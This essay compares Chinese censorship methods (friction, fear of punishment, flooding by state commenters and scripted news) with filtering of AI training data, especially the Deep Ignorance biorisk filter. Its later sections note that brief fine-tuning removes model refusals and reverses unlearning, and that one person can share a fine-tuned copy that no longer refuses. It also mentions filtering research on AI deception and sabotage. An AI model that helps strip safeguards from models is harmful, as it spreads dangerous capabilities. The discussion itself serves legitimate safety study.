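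She argues that the state mostly threatens journalists and prominent voices partly because they are few enough to watch, while threatening all their readers would take far more police. In a passage that Chen and Yang quote, she writes that the system "poses very few explicit constraints" for an ordinary citizen.

Punishment can be added to the cost model. If a reader thinks that she has a chance *q* of a punishment that would cost her *F* minutes, she looks only if

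*v* > *c* + *t* + *qF*

Suppose the punishment is a year in prison, which is 525,600 minutes, and she puts her chance of receiving it at 1 in 100,000. Then *qF* is a little over 5 minutes, about the same as the friction in the first example. Punishment can therefore be very rare and still deter casual readers, provided they have heard of it. This could be true even if few people admit in a survey to being afraid.

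The prison terms for widely shared posts give ordinary users reason to worry, but there is little direct evidence of how such rules affect ordinary people on the mainland. The clearest example comes from Hong Kong, where Beijing imposed a security law in June 2020 with penalties of up to life imprisonment for secession or subversion. *Analyzing protest mobilization on Telegram* recounts that people took down their Twitter and Facebook accounts, shops removed notes supporting the protests, and journalists erased their names from digital archives. People did this even though Twitter had not been made slower or harder to reach. However, Hong Kong had just been through a year of mass protest and arrests, and many people had old posts to worry about, so their reaction may be a poor guide to how people would react in a quieter mainland city.

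In Xinjiang, the far-western region where the state's surveillance of Uyghurs is heaviest, fear and friction are hard to tell apart. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) found signs that very few people there used VPNs and that connections to sites such as Google mostly failed. The report does not establish whether the authorities had successfully blocked the VPNs or people were too afraid to use them.

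Friction probably explains more of ordinary users' behaviour than fear does on most of the mainland in the 2010s, the period covered by nearly all the data in Roberts and in Chen and Yang. The case is weaker for the mid-2020s. If police could tie VPN traffic to named people, a capability requested in recent tender documents, *q* would rise for everyone.

### The block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after sit-ins began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which people on the mainland had used freely until then. Hobbs and Roberts studied how its users responded.

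Much of the effort of using a VPN comes at the start, when a person has to find one and set it up. After that, it opens every blocked site. Suppose the setup takes an hour. If reading blocked news is worth one minute of effort a month to her, she would need five years to make up that hour. She would need only six days if she also wanted a blocked app that was worth ten minutes a day, and she could then read the news with almost no extra effort. A government that blocks something popular therefore risks lowering the friction on everything else it has blocked.

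To see who stayed on Instagram, Hobbs and Roberts collected posts that users had tagged with a location on the mainland. After the block, anyone posting from there needed a VPN or something similar. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, which is 53 percent of the earlier number. They estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got over the Firewall to stay on Instagram, though this is rough because it depends on how many users tag their posts. One VPN app rose in a day from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, as we would expect if they valued the service more.

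Many of them then went to sites that had been inaccessible for years. New Twitter accounts on the mainland rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. The newcomers did not look like dissidents. Four in five had set their account to Chinese, compared with 39 percent of existing users, and nearly 80 percent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Blocked political pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia also gained about 160,000 views that day, including pages on the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, Chinese leaders past and present, and the list of websites blocked in China.

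Twitter use on the mainland did not rise noticeably in the first two days of the protests, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, where people had the most reason to follow events. This suggests that news from Hong Kong would not have drawn people to Twitter without a block.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious or angry and draws them to it. Instagram itself lost users when it was blocked. Those who stayed wanted to keep looking at photographs, and the tool they used to get round the block also gave them access to political material. However, some did notice the politics of the block. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes users who were deeply frustrated by such obviously political censorship, and others who blamed the Hong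 Kong protesters for it.

A small part of the effect lasted for years. When the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Twitter users who had signed up in the week after the block joined the discussion in about three times the numbers expected from a normal week's sign-ups. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so the average newcomer was roughly half as likely to take part as someone who had joined in a normal week.

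The government may still have got what it wanted. If officials mainly feared pictures of police using tear gas in Hong Kong, cutting the number of Instagram users by nearly half at the right moment may have mattered more to them than several million new VPN users. The Firewall also became harder to get round in the following months, and by January 2015 VPN companies were reporting disruption. Nobody outside the government knows whether this was a response to the new users.

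### The COVID-19 outbreak

In early 2020 demand for information rose in China without any new block. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the weeks after 23 January, when the authorities locked down Wuhan. The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland locations quickly rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, and was still about 10 percent above the earlier level after the lockdown. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still double a month later. If the 10 percent rise applied to all of Twitter's estimated 3.2 million mainland users, about 320,000 people joined because of the crisis.

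The newcomers also followed political accounts. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had 3.63 times as many new followers from the mainland as earlier growth would have produced, and activists had 2.97 times as many. Between 88 and 90 percent of these followers still followed such accounts a year later. State media accounts gained only slightly. Followers in Hong Kong, who had always had access to Twitter, were the comparison group.

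Chang and colleagues then used Wikipedia to test whether people were looking only for news about the virus. They compared views of pages about current leaders, which a crisis should raise anywhere, with views of pages about past leaders, which have little to do with an epidemic. Each number below is the growth in views between December 2019 and the lockdown, relative to the rest of Wikipedia in the same language. A value of 1 means that views of those pages grew at the same rate as views of the rest.

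| Wikipedia language | Current leaders | Past leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| German | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| Italian | 3.29 | 1.17 |
| Russian | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| Persian | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On Chinese Wikipedia, views of pages that the Firewall had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015 also grew by 15 percent more than views of other pages. Chang and colleagues conclude that this interest in long-hidden subjects is specific to censored countries. The table supports this, but less clearly than they suggest, since views of pages about past leaders also rose on the German and Italian Wikipedias. The Chinese figures also include readers in Taiwan and elsewhere, because Wikipedia's public data do not include readers' locations.

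China had more than 700 million internet users by 2016, so 320,000 people are less than 0.05 percent of them. A severe national crisis made many people seek out censored information, but most of the country still did not join Twitter.

### Low demand and low visibility

Friction works best when people don't much want the blocked material and don't notice the block. The Beijing students had little interest in foreign news until the quizzes showed them its value. Instagram's users were already in the habit of using it, and the epidemic gave people an urgent reason to look beyond official news.

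Visibility matters partly because it affects demand. A reader who finds that a familiar site has disappeared overnight learns that officials considered it worth hiding, and may raise her guess of *v*, whereas giving up on a slow page teaches her nothing about its contents. This happened on a small scale in April 2016, during Chen and Yang's experiment, when the Firewall blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of Chinese leaders. Students who recognised the reason spent significantly more time reading it.

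Knowing about censorship in general seems to matter much less. Fewer than 1 percent of the students said at the start that they were unaware of it, yet most of the students still didn't look for foreign news. Roberts's survey showed that the wider population is less well informed. Losing something they were using seems to be what provokes people. A chatbot's refusal is also easy to notice, but the user may never have known the answer she is missing.

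The government has ways of keeping both demand and visibility low. It slowed Google's services for years before blocking them in 2014, which gave users time to drift to Chinese alternatives. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong and five in Taiwan. The government also tolerates most VPNs. According to Chen and Yang, officials had the technical means to disrupt them thoroughly but mostly held back, presumably because businesses relied on them. They cut off some of the cheaper services for short periods, such as during the legislature's annual session in March. A company that needs foreign websites can pay for a better connection, but a student with a passing interest in the news will probably wait or forget about it.

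### A second firewall in Henan

Recent measurements show that one province blocks websites much more bluntly. In August 2023, internet users in Henan, a central province and China's third most populous, began reporting that they couldn't open websites that worked elsewhere in the country. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that Henan had its own firewall inside the national one.

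Researchers rented servers in Henan, in six other places in China, and abroad, and sent connection requests between them that named popular websites. They set up the servers never to send a reset, the signal that cuts a connection, so any reset that arrived must have come from equipment in between. Of the 10,000 popular domains they tested in July 2024, the national firewall blocked about 479 on connections leaving China. Henan's equipment blocked an average of 122, including on connections to other Chinese provinces, and the two systems together blocked 594. The researchers found no regional firewall in the other six places.

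They also tested much longer lists of domains between November 2023 and March 2025, with a gap of several months. Henan blocked 4.2 million domains at some point in that period, compared with 741,542 for the national firewall, a figure given in Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). The difference is a poor measure of how much political material each firewall blocks, because much of Henan's total came from rules covering whole categories of address, such as everything ending in .com.au, the usual ending for Australian businesses.

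Local sources told Radio Free Asia that officials may be blocking too much because they are unsure what their superiors want and fear being blamed. The broadcaster also reported a claim by an engineer in neighbouring Hebei that his province, along with Tibet and Xinjiang, had run similar systems for at least four years. Wu and colleagues did not test those three places, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

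Henan's firewall is easier to get past than the national one. Wu and colleagues found flaws in the way it reads connection requests and used them to design simple workarounds, which several popular circumvention tools have since adopted. The workarounds help only people who use such tools. Most people in Henan probably never try to open an Australian company's website, so they aren't inconvenienced by the extra blocking and don't notice it. The risk for the authorities comes from the users who did notice, and who complained online that sites they had been using no longer worked. When Instagram was blocked, people in the same position went looking for VPNs. The researchers measured which domains the Henan firewall blocked, not how people reacted, so it isn't known whether the same thing happened there.

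## How does the Chinese state use volume to bury information, and does it work?

The Chinese state floods social media with posts by its pseudonymous commenters, known as the Fifty Cent Party. It also floods newspapers with articles that the central government supplies.

Journalists, activists and most scholars long assumed that the Fifty Cent Party argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that Chinese internet users thought so too. They sampled 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of being members. About 65 percent of these posts taunted foreign countries or took a side in a controversy. Only 5 percent were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and thanks to revolutionary heroes. But the accusers were apparently guessing, since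 the accused included a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank.

### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to show that they had completed their assignments. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Nearly all came from more than 200 government bodies, including the tax bureau and the district court. The researchers found no sign that anyone received 50 cents a post, or any extra pay.

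They read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued or taunted. If 5 percent of all the posts had done so, the chance of drawing none would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. They found a few in a longer search. In one, the writer told readers to unfollow several well-known commentators and claimed that Weibo had signed people up to follow them as a form of brainwashing.

Commenters might have reported only the posts their superiors wanted to see. To check, the researchers downloaded everything they could find from 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails. They then looked for commenters the emails did not mention, first in Zhanggong and then in 100 randomly chosen counties across China. The percentages below exclude personal and commercial posts.

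| Source of posts | Cheerleading | Uncontroversial praise or suggestions | Factual reports | Argument or taunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked emails | 80% | 14% | very few | almost none |
| Accounts named in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| Other suspected accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | about 4% |
| Suspected accounts in 100 counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |

An account counted as suspected if it had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post by the local government's Weibo account. Of the 498 known accounts, 202 met both conditions. Argument and taunting made up about 5 percent of the posts on those accounts and 11 percent on the rest, so the search may slightly understate how much commenters argue.

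The rules could also catch a retired official or a keen local resident, so the researchers posed as ordinary users and sent private messages to a sample of suspected commenters. They praised a comment and asked whether its author had any experience of "public opinion guidance management", the government's term for this work, or of online commenting. Among those who replied, 59 percent of suspected commenters said yes, compared with 57 percent of known commenters and 19 percent of a random group of other users.

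The matching percentages support the method, but less firmly than they appear to. Anyone who often comments online could truthfully answer yes, and people who comment on government pages probably comment online more often than the random group. Only 6.5 percent of people replied. King and colleagues also withheld the sample size for safety reasons, so nobody else can work out how many ordinary users the comparison could have missed.

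### The estimate of 448 million

King and colleagues estimated the national total by scaling up from Zhanggong:

1. The emails contained 30,215 posts from one 365-day period. The two rules had found 1,031 accounts in the district, 202 of them in the emails, so the researchers multiplied by 1,031/202 to get about 154,000 posts.
2. Zhanggong had roughly 290,000 internet users, which gives 0.531 posts per user.
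3. Applying that rate to about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing 10.65 million by 14.68 million users in Jiangxi gave 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying this by China's 617.58 million users gave 448 million.

The last two steps use different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. If both used the same count, it would cancel out, and the total would be 0.531 × 617.58 million, or about 328 million, more than a quarter lower than the published figure. Both totals assume that other propaganda offices are as active, relative to population, as Zhanggong's, and a margin of error can't be calculated from the data.

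About 53 percent of the fabricated posts appeared on government websites, where they could make up a large share of all comments. They were rare on commercial sites. King and colleagues put them at one post in 178, but they appear to have divided the number of commercial posts by all 448 million fabricated ones, including those on government sites. Their own estimate of 212 million fabricated posts among 80 billion posts on commercial sites gives about one in 380. If commenters had spread these posts evenly over the year, hardly anyone would have noticed them.

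### Distraction or routine propaganda?

About four-fifths of the posts in the emails came in eight bursts. The largest, of more than 18,000 posts, praised martyrs around Qingming, the spring festival when families tend graves. Others accompanied a Party plenum, local political meetings, Martyrs' Day and the anniversary of a regional subsidy. Only two, with about 4,600 posts between them, followed unexpected violence: riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013 and an explosion at a railway station in Xinjiang's capital in 2014.

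After the Shanshan riots, the propaganda office circulated an email at 5.30 p.m. that pointed to three popular posts about Xinjiang. At 8 p.m. it reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic growth and Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. King and colleagues infer that such posts are meant to distract people from events that could lead to collective action. Changing the subject may end a discussion that arguing would tend to prolong. Roberts also reports that commenters told the artist Ai Weiwei they often had instructions to draw attention away from unwelcome stories.

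The Shanshan emails are the strongest evidence for the inference, because a district on the other side of the country had no other obvious reason to start writing about its economy that evening. The larger bursts are much more ambiguous, because a propaganda office would praise martyrs at Qingming whether or not it feared a protest. King and colleagues accept that some of the activity could be routine, but reply that Qingming has a history of protest and that officials receive orders to be more vigilant then. But then routine propaganda and deliberate distraction would both produce posts on the same days.

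The finding that commenters rarely argue also conflicts with earlier work. King and colleagues cite the political scientist Rongbin Han, who used leaked directives and press reports about commenters' training to describe commenters as spreading state propaganda and defusing crises. King and colleagues object that he had no posts confirmed to be by commenters and had to identify them partly by whether they sounded official. Some of the people who argue most fiercely for the government are unpaid volunteers, whom readers can't easily tell from employees.

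Still, one district's emails can't show what every part of the state does. King and colleagues found anecdotal evidence that the police and the Communist Youth League might also fabricate posts, perhaps under different instructions. Their search across 100 counties does not settle this, because they were looking for accounts similar to those in Zhanggong. There is good evidence that local propaganda offices mostly cheer, but we don't know whether other state bodies employ people to argue.

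The evidence that the centre directs the work is better. In February 2014 Xi called on officials to improve their guidance of online opinion. Zhanggong's commenters opened 156 accounts that month, compared with a monthly average of 7.7 over the two years. When an early draft of the study reached the press, an editorial in *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Party's *People's Daily*, defended such guidance as necessary and did not dispute the findings. King and colleagues treat this as tacit confirmation. The editorial does little to support the national total, though, because its writers may well have had no better count.

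### The same article in many newspapers

Under Mao, newspapers reprinted *People's Daily* articles when instructed to. The government loosened this control after 1979, then tightened it after the 1989 protests and told newspapers to follow Xinhua, the state news agency, on important events.

To measure the practice, Roberts collected 82,972 articles from 17 provincial newspapers in 2012. She used a program that groups articles by their vocabulary to identify 28 themes in those that cited Xinhua, and chose the 50 most typical articles on each. She then compared each of these with every other article in the collection. If *p* is the share of one article's words that also appear in the other, and *q* is the share in the opposite direction, their similarity is

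√(*pq*)

Most pairs of articles scored about 0.1 for shared wording, and Roberts counted a pair as coordinated if it scored above 0.8. She chose that threshold by looking at known near-copies. For example, if 90 percent of one article's words appear in a second, and 75 percent of the second's words appear in the first, the score is 0.82. On average, articles on corruption or on the official slogan "scientific development" appeared in about ten newspapers, while entertainment stories appeared in less than one other paper. Coordination was never complete, which Roberts attributes partly to conflicts within the Party.

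Hannah Waight, Yin Yuan, Roberts and Brandon Stewart studied the practice over a longer period in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025). According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief on the study, they looked for near-identical articles that at least ten of 46 newspapers published on the same day. Weather reports and football results rarely formed such large clusters. The researchers also checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives to separate articles that newspapers had to print from those they chose to buy from elsewhere.

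These scripted articles rose from 6.1 percent of the articles in Party newspapers in 2012 to 7.8 percent in 2022. The newspapers were also publishing fewer articles, and a 22 percent fall in the total would produce this rise even if the number of scripted articles stayed the same. A falling total does not as easily explain the change on front pages, where the scripted share rose from 6.7 percent in 2012 to 20.3 percent in 2021. Newspapers also increasingly copied the scripts word for word. SCCEI reports that the scripted share in Party papers exceeded half on the most sensitive political days, though the study's abstract gives a peak of 30 percent for major newspapers. The scripts covered subjects from diplomacy to heavy rain, and copies on the web also end up in the text used to train language models.

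### Crowding information out of view

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, ten of them about a riot, and someone reads 20 at random. If a share *u* of the feed is about the riot, the chance that a person who reads *k* posts sees at least one about it is approximately

1 − (1 − *u*)^*k*

In this example, the chance of seeing a riot post is 18 percent. Adding 9,000 posts about martyrs cuts it to 2 percent, and deleting nine of the ten riot posts has about the same effect.

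Flooding therefore takes far more work than deletion when censors can find what they want to remove. But flooding doesn't require them to find it, and it leaves no removal notice to annoy people. Flooding is also less effective than the example suggests, because nobody reads a feed at random. Popular posts and friends' posts get more attention, and an account with ten followers will reach few people unless it comments under something popular.

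King and colleagues could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone. *The softening of Chinese digital propaganda* reviews research which found that state media also post openly and in bulk to become more visible, and often prefer soft news to hard news. Publishing more makes people more likely to see the material, but it does not show what they would otherwise have read.

The newspaper study gives clearer evidence of scripted articles crowding the page. In the weeks before the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020, a collection of 708 newspapers usually carried fewer than 50 articles a day about the new virus, nearly all of them scripted. After the lockdown there were 10,000 to 15,000 a day. The early weeks look more like suppression than flooding, because there was almost no other coverage for the scripts to crowd out. SCCEI also notes that public interest, measured by searches on Baidu,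 rose while independent reporting lagged behind. The scripts evidently did not stop people from looking for more. Flooding, like friction, probably works best on people with little interest in a subject.

### Changing beliefs

Repetition could also persuade people. Roberts searched Google for ten 15-character strings from each of her selected articles. She estimated that an article carried by 11 newspapers instead of ten would have 83 more results on Sina's website, 21 more on Blogspot and 45 more on the web as a whole. The figure for the whole web should not be smaller than the figure for Sina, so the counts are probably rough.

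Roberts argues that bloggers were picking up the newspapers' language. Fifty Cent Party members may have posted some of the copies, as she acknowledges, but they had little reason to write on Blogspot, which the Firewall blocks. The Sina results are less convincing because its site is also a news portal. In the later study, about 10 percent of the headline stories on its homepage were scripted, so some of the matches may be the original articles. Important news could also lead more newspapers and bloggers to write about it, and some bloggers may have copied sentences to mock them.

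In surveys, people who use more state-controlled media support the government more, but they may choose those media because they already support it. Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing is better evidence that what people read affects what they believe, because students who read foreign news came to trust the central government less. The experiment did not test flooding, but if flooding keeps people from such news, it could protect that trust without persuading anyone.

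Cheerleading might make people feel better about life and, by extension, the government. King and colleagues think any such effect is small, but they present no measurement of it and suggest that an experiment could test it.

Heavy propaganda may also put readers off. Widmer (2023) observes that people who find domestic news uninformative may read less of it, which would limit its power to persuade. But a government that wants silence could still benefit. Talgatova (2026) argues that disinformation can silence people indirectly, if they lose trust in information and disengage.

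### Signalling strength

Some scholars think that propaganda works even when nobody believes it, because only a powerful government could make every newspaper print the same thing. A reader who sees this may conclude that resistance is hopeless. Roberts objects that a government sending such a signal would want credit for it, whereas the Chinese government hides its role in online comments. King and colleagues similarly reject the idea that these comments warn people of surveillance, because readers don't know which ones the government wrote.

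These replies are persuasive for pseudonymous posts but much weaker for newspapers. Readers can often recognise an official article, and identical front pages during a Party congress make the government's control easy to see. Scripted articles could therefore serve partly to signal the government's power. Counts of articles can't test this, because they don't measure what readers concluded about that power.

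## Which of these strategies does a training-data filter resemble?

A training-data filter most closely resembles targeted deletion, since it removes chosen documents and leaves the rest of the corpus in place. But the comparison fails in several places because a language model is very different from a person reading on a phone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes one filter in enough detail to show where it fails.

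The team came from the University of Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. They wanted a model that would contain little knowledge of biological weapons even if anyone could download and alter its weights.

### One filter, step by step

The filter did not target instructions for making weapons. It targeted what the team calls proxy knowledge, meaning virology and laboratory techniques that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would have to know. The developers of WMDP-Bio, an existing test of such knowledge, had collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used both collections to build the filter:

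1. A language model, Llama 3.3, read 15,231 of the 24,453 papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if the unwanted papers made up at least 40 percent of its occurrences, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They include "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".
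2. A simple program looked for these terms in every document in the corpus. Documents with fewer than two stayed in.
3. Documents with two or more went to a classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 examples. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added ordinary web pages. The classifier read long documents in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk was enough to flag the whole document.
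4. The team removed every document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. A document could therefore go even if the classifier put the chance that it was unwanted at little more than 1 percent.

For the two filtered models it tested most, the team skipped the classifier in pretraining and removed everything the blocklist flagged. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the annealing stage, the last stretch of training on selected data. A third, "extra weak" version used the classifier throughout and removed only documents that scored above 0.5.

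| Filter | Removed from pretraining data | Removed from annealing data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 9.36% (blocklist alone) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist alone) | 4.96% (blocklist, then classifier) |
| Extra weak | 0.94% (blocklist, then classifier) | 2.02% (blocklist, then classifier) |

The pretraining data held about 410 million documents, so 8.42 percent is roughly 34.5 million.

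Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout took 0.83 percent of the computing needed to train the model. About two-thirds of that went to having Llama label and rewrite examples. A developer has to do this only once, so the filter's share could be smaller for a much larger model.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The training-data filter and Chinese censors search for unwanted material in much the same way. The filter's blocklist flags documents for a classifier to check, much as keyword software on many Chinese platforms flags posts for a human censor. In the annealing data, the classifier confirmed about 53 percent of the flagged documents. Both systems also tend to remove too much. Staff at Chinese government websites face penalties for missing a post, and O'Brien and colleagues accepted more wrongly removed documents so that they would miss fewer unwanted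 ones.

Unlike internet censorship, pretraining has nothing that corresponds to friction in Roberts's sense, because the model can't go looking for a missing document. This is true even if a filter misses some documents and so makes a subject rare instead of absent, since the model can't make up for the scarcity by searching longer, as a person could. In tests, the blocklist missed about 2 percent of the unwanted documents.

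Once the model is in use, the filter again resembles friction, because a user can paste a paper into a question, connect the model to a search engine, or fine-tune it. The filtered models could use information that the team gave them. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a search tool that finds dangerous text for the model would also find it for the user directly, so the model may not help the user much.

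A training-data filter also differs from deletion because it affects every user of the model. Chinese censors mostly delete posts after some people have read them, and those readers can keep copies. A filter acts before the model has learned anything, so vaccine researchers and would-be attackers get the same gap, and neither can pay to have a document put back into pretraining.

This claim has exceptions too. The removed document is usually still on the web, other documents may repeat its contents, and another developer may train on it. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter the training data for everyone, then let trusted users' models search a database of the missing knowledge. Access would then depend on the user, much as Chinese businesses can reach foreign websites more easily than students can. This would do little to restrict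 access through a downloadable model, because users could supply their own documents.

A filter is also unlikely to provoke a reaction like the one that followed the block of Instagram, because people who use a filtered model never had an unfiltered version. The people who wrote the removed documents receive no notice either. If the model gives a poor answer about a virus, the user will probably assume that it is bad at virology. People can still object later if a developer announces the filter or researchers examine the corpus, but the decision would be months or years old by then, and reversing it would require training the model again.

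In both Chinese censorship and the training-data filter, somebody picks subjects by what they could help people do, and the people or programs doing the removing mostly check whether a text is about one of those subjects. The censors that King and colleagues studied judged posts by the event they discussed, so they deleted praise along with criticism. The filter's designers chose their subject because of what the knowledge could help someone do, and the filter then removed papers on how to treat a virus along with papers on how it spreads. Saying that a filter removes a subject while Chinese censors remove whatever could help people act therefore overstates the difference.

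Censorship and filtering differ more clearly in the kind of action they are meant to prevent. A protest needs many people who know about the same event at the same time, so censors can wait for a burst of discussion and tolerate a few posts that slip through. Someone building a weapon needs the right facts and may not need anyone else, so it would make no sense for the filter to wait until a subject becomes popular.

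Both sides also have exceptions. China blocks websites on whole topics. *Automatically Generating a Large, Culture-Specific Blocklist for China* (2018) lists political dissent, religious assembly and privacy technology among them, and only some of these have much to do with organising a crowd. On the AI side, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing AI research papers that describe effective ways for a model to deceive people or sabotage their work, and documents that encourage such behaviour. A filter that removed such encouragement would select texts by their likely effect.

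Filters for abusive language also select text more by its manner than by its subject, and they seem to work less reliably. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas it can learn a scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it. If so, this would explain why deleting documents suits some purposes much better than others.

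### Where do other methods fit?

A model's refusals resemble friction, because the knowledge is still in the weights but takes effort to get out. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo the safeguards developers add after pretraining. They quote earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model still has.

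Unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model, has so far mostly acted like friction rather than deletion. One method, circuit breaking, trains a small set of extra weights on two collections of text, one ordinary and one unwanted. The weights keep the model's internal activity as it was on ordinary text but push it in an unrelated direction on unwanted text, so that the model can no longer use what it has learned. Modest fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, so little of it seems to have disappeared. A method that erased the knowledge would count as deletion.

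Everyone in China who wants to visit a website blocked by the Great Firewall has to get a VPN, but only one person has to overcome the friction on a downloadable model. Once she has fine-tuned the model until it stops refusing, she can upload the altered copy, and everyone else only needs to download it.

Adding synthetic text resembles flooding, though it works by a different route. Unlike a person skimming a feed, a model in pretraining processes every document it receives, so other text can't hide one. But added text can outweigh it. Suppose a share *u* of the documents that contain a certain sentence end it with the true answer, and the rest end it with a false one. If the model gives the true answer probability *p*, its average error is

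−*u* log *p* − (1 − *u*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = *u*. With 10 true documents and 990 false ones, training would push the model towards giving the true answer a probability of 1 percent. Real models also use the surrounding text, so they may learn that the answer in the textbooks differs from the one in the forum posts. Irrelevant text would have much less effect. Posts about revolutionary martyrs may distract a reader from a riot, but they don't change which words are likely to follow a sentence about it. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology documents into the annealing data and found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

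Filtering usually involves adding text as well as removing it. A model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone, so researchers try to keep the total amount the same. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining documents twice. In the annealing stage, they replaced what the weak filter removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. A deleted Weibo post leaves a gap or a notice, but filters of this kind fill the space with other text, which also slightly changes the proportions of the corpus.

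Fear has no real counterpart in pretraining, because removing a document can't make the model expect a punishment. Reinforcement learning in post-training looks more like punishment, because it makes answers that people or other models rated badly less likely. But it changes the weights directly, whether or not the model expects a punishment. Threats do affect users and developers. A provider can close the account of a user who asks about weapons, and the risk of lawsuits makes developers reluctant to discuss their training data.

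### Documents removed by mistake

The best-known evidence on wrongful removal concerns a much cruder filter. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers had made from an April 2019 copy of the web. The Google researchers had removed every page containing even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

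The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text. A likely reason is that long articles and books have more chances to contain a listed word, and one is enough to remove a document.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

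The filter also removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6.2 percent of those in English associated with white speakers. The researchers could not tell who had written each page, so they used a program that estimates dialect from word choice. Some words on the blocklist are common in African American English, and the program may have assigned pages to that dialect partly because they contained those words. This could exaggerate the gap, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text at all.

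The *Deep Ignorance* filter is more careful because it requires two terms instead of one, its list covers a single subject, and a classifier can overrule the list. Still, in a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, only 44 percent of the documents the blocklist flagged were on the unwanted subject. About 36 percent of that mixture was unwanted, far more than in an ordinary sample of the web, so the blocklist was probably wrong much more often on the real corpus.

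The blocklist alone removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, whereas the filter's extra weak version removed 0.94 percent. If the classifier was right about these documents, only about one in nine of those that the blocklist removed was on the subject. This estimate is rough, because the classifier is imperfect and a different threshold would change it, but most of the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist removed were probably harmless.

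Even with the classifier added at its low threshold, the weak filter wrongly removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about hiding his software's source code. Removing non-technical pages about the pandemic was a common mistake. O'Brien and colleagues think passages in other languages may also have confused the classifier, which they trained only on English.

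The removals did little damage to the model's scores on general tests. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems right if the purpose is to preserve average performance. But the tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, so they would probably not show whether the model had become worse at discussing how the pandemic affected sport or the price of oil. A high average score could similarly hide poor performance on one dialect.

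Outsiders can check for such losses only if they can see what the filter removed. Dodge and colleagues published versions of C4 from before and after the blocklist was applied, so anyone could compare them. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but, as a precaution, held back the removed documents. This is understandable for a filter aimed at biological weapons, but it makes a similar audit harder.

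### What have developers disclosed?

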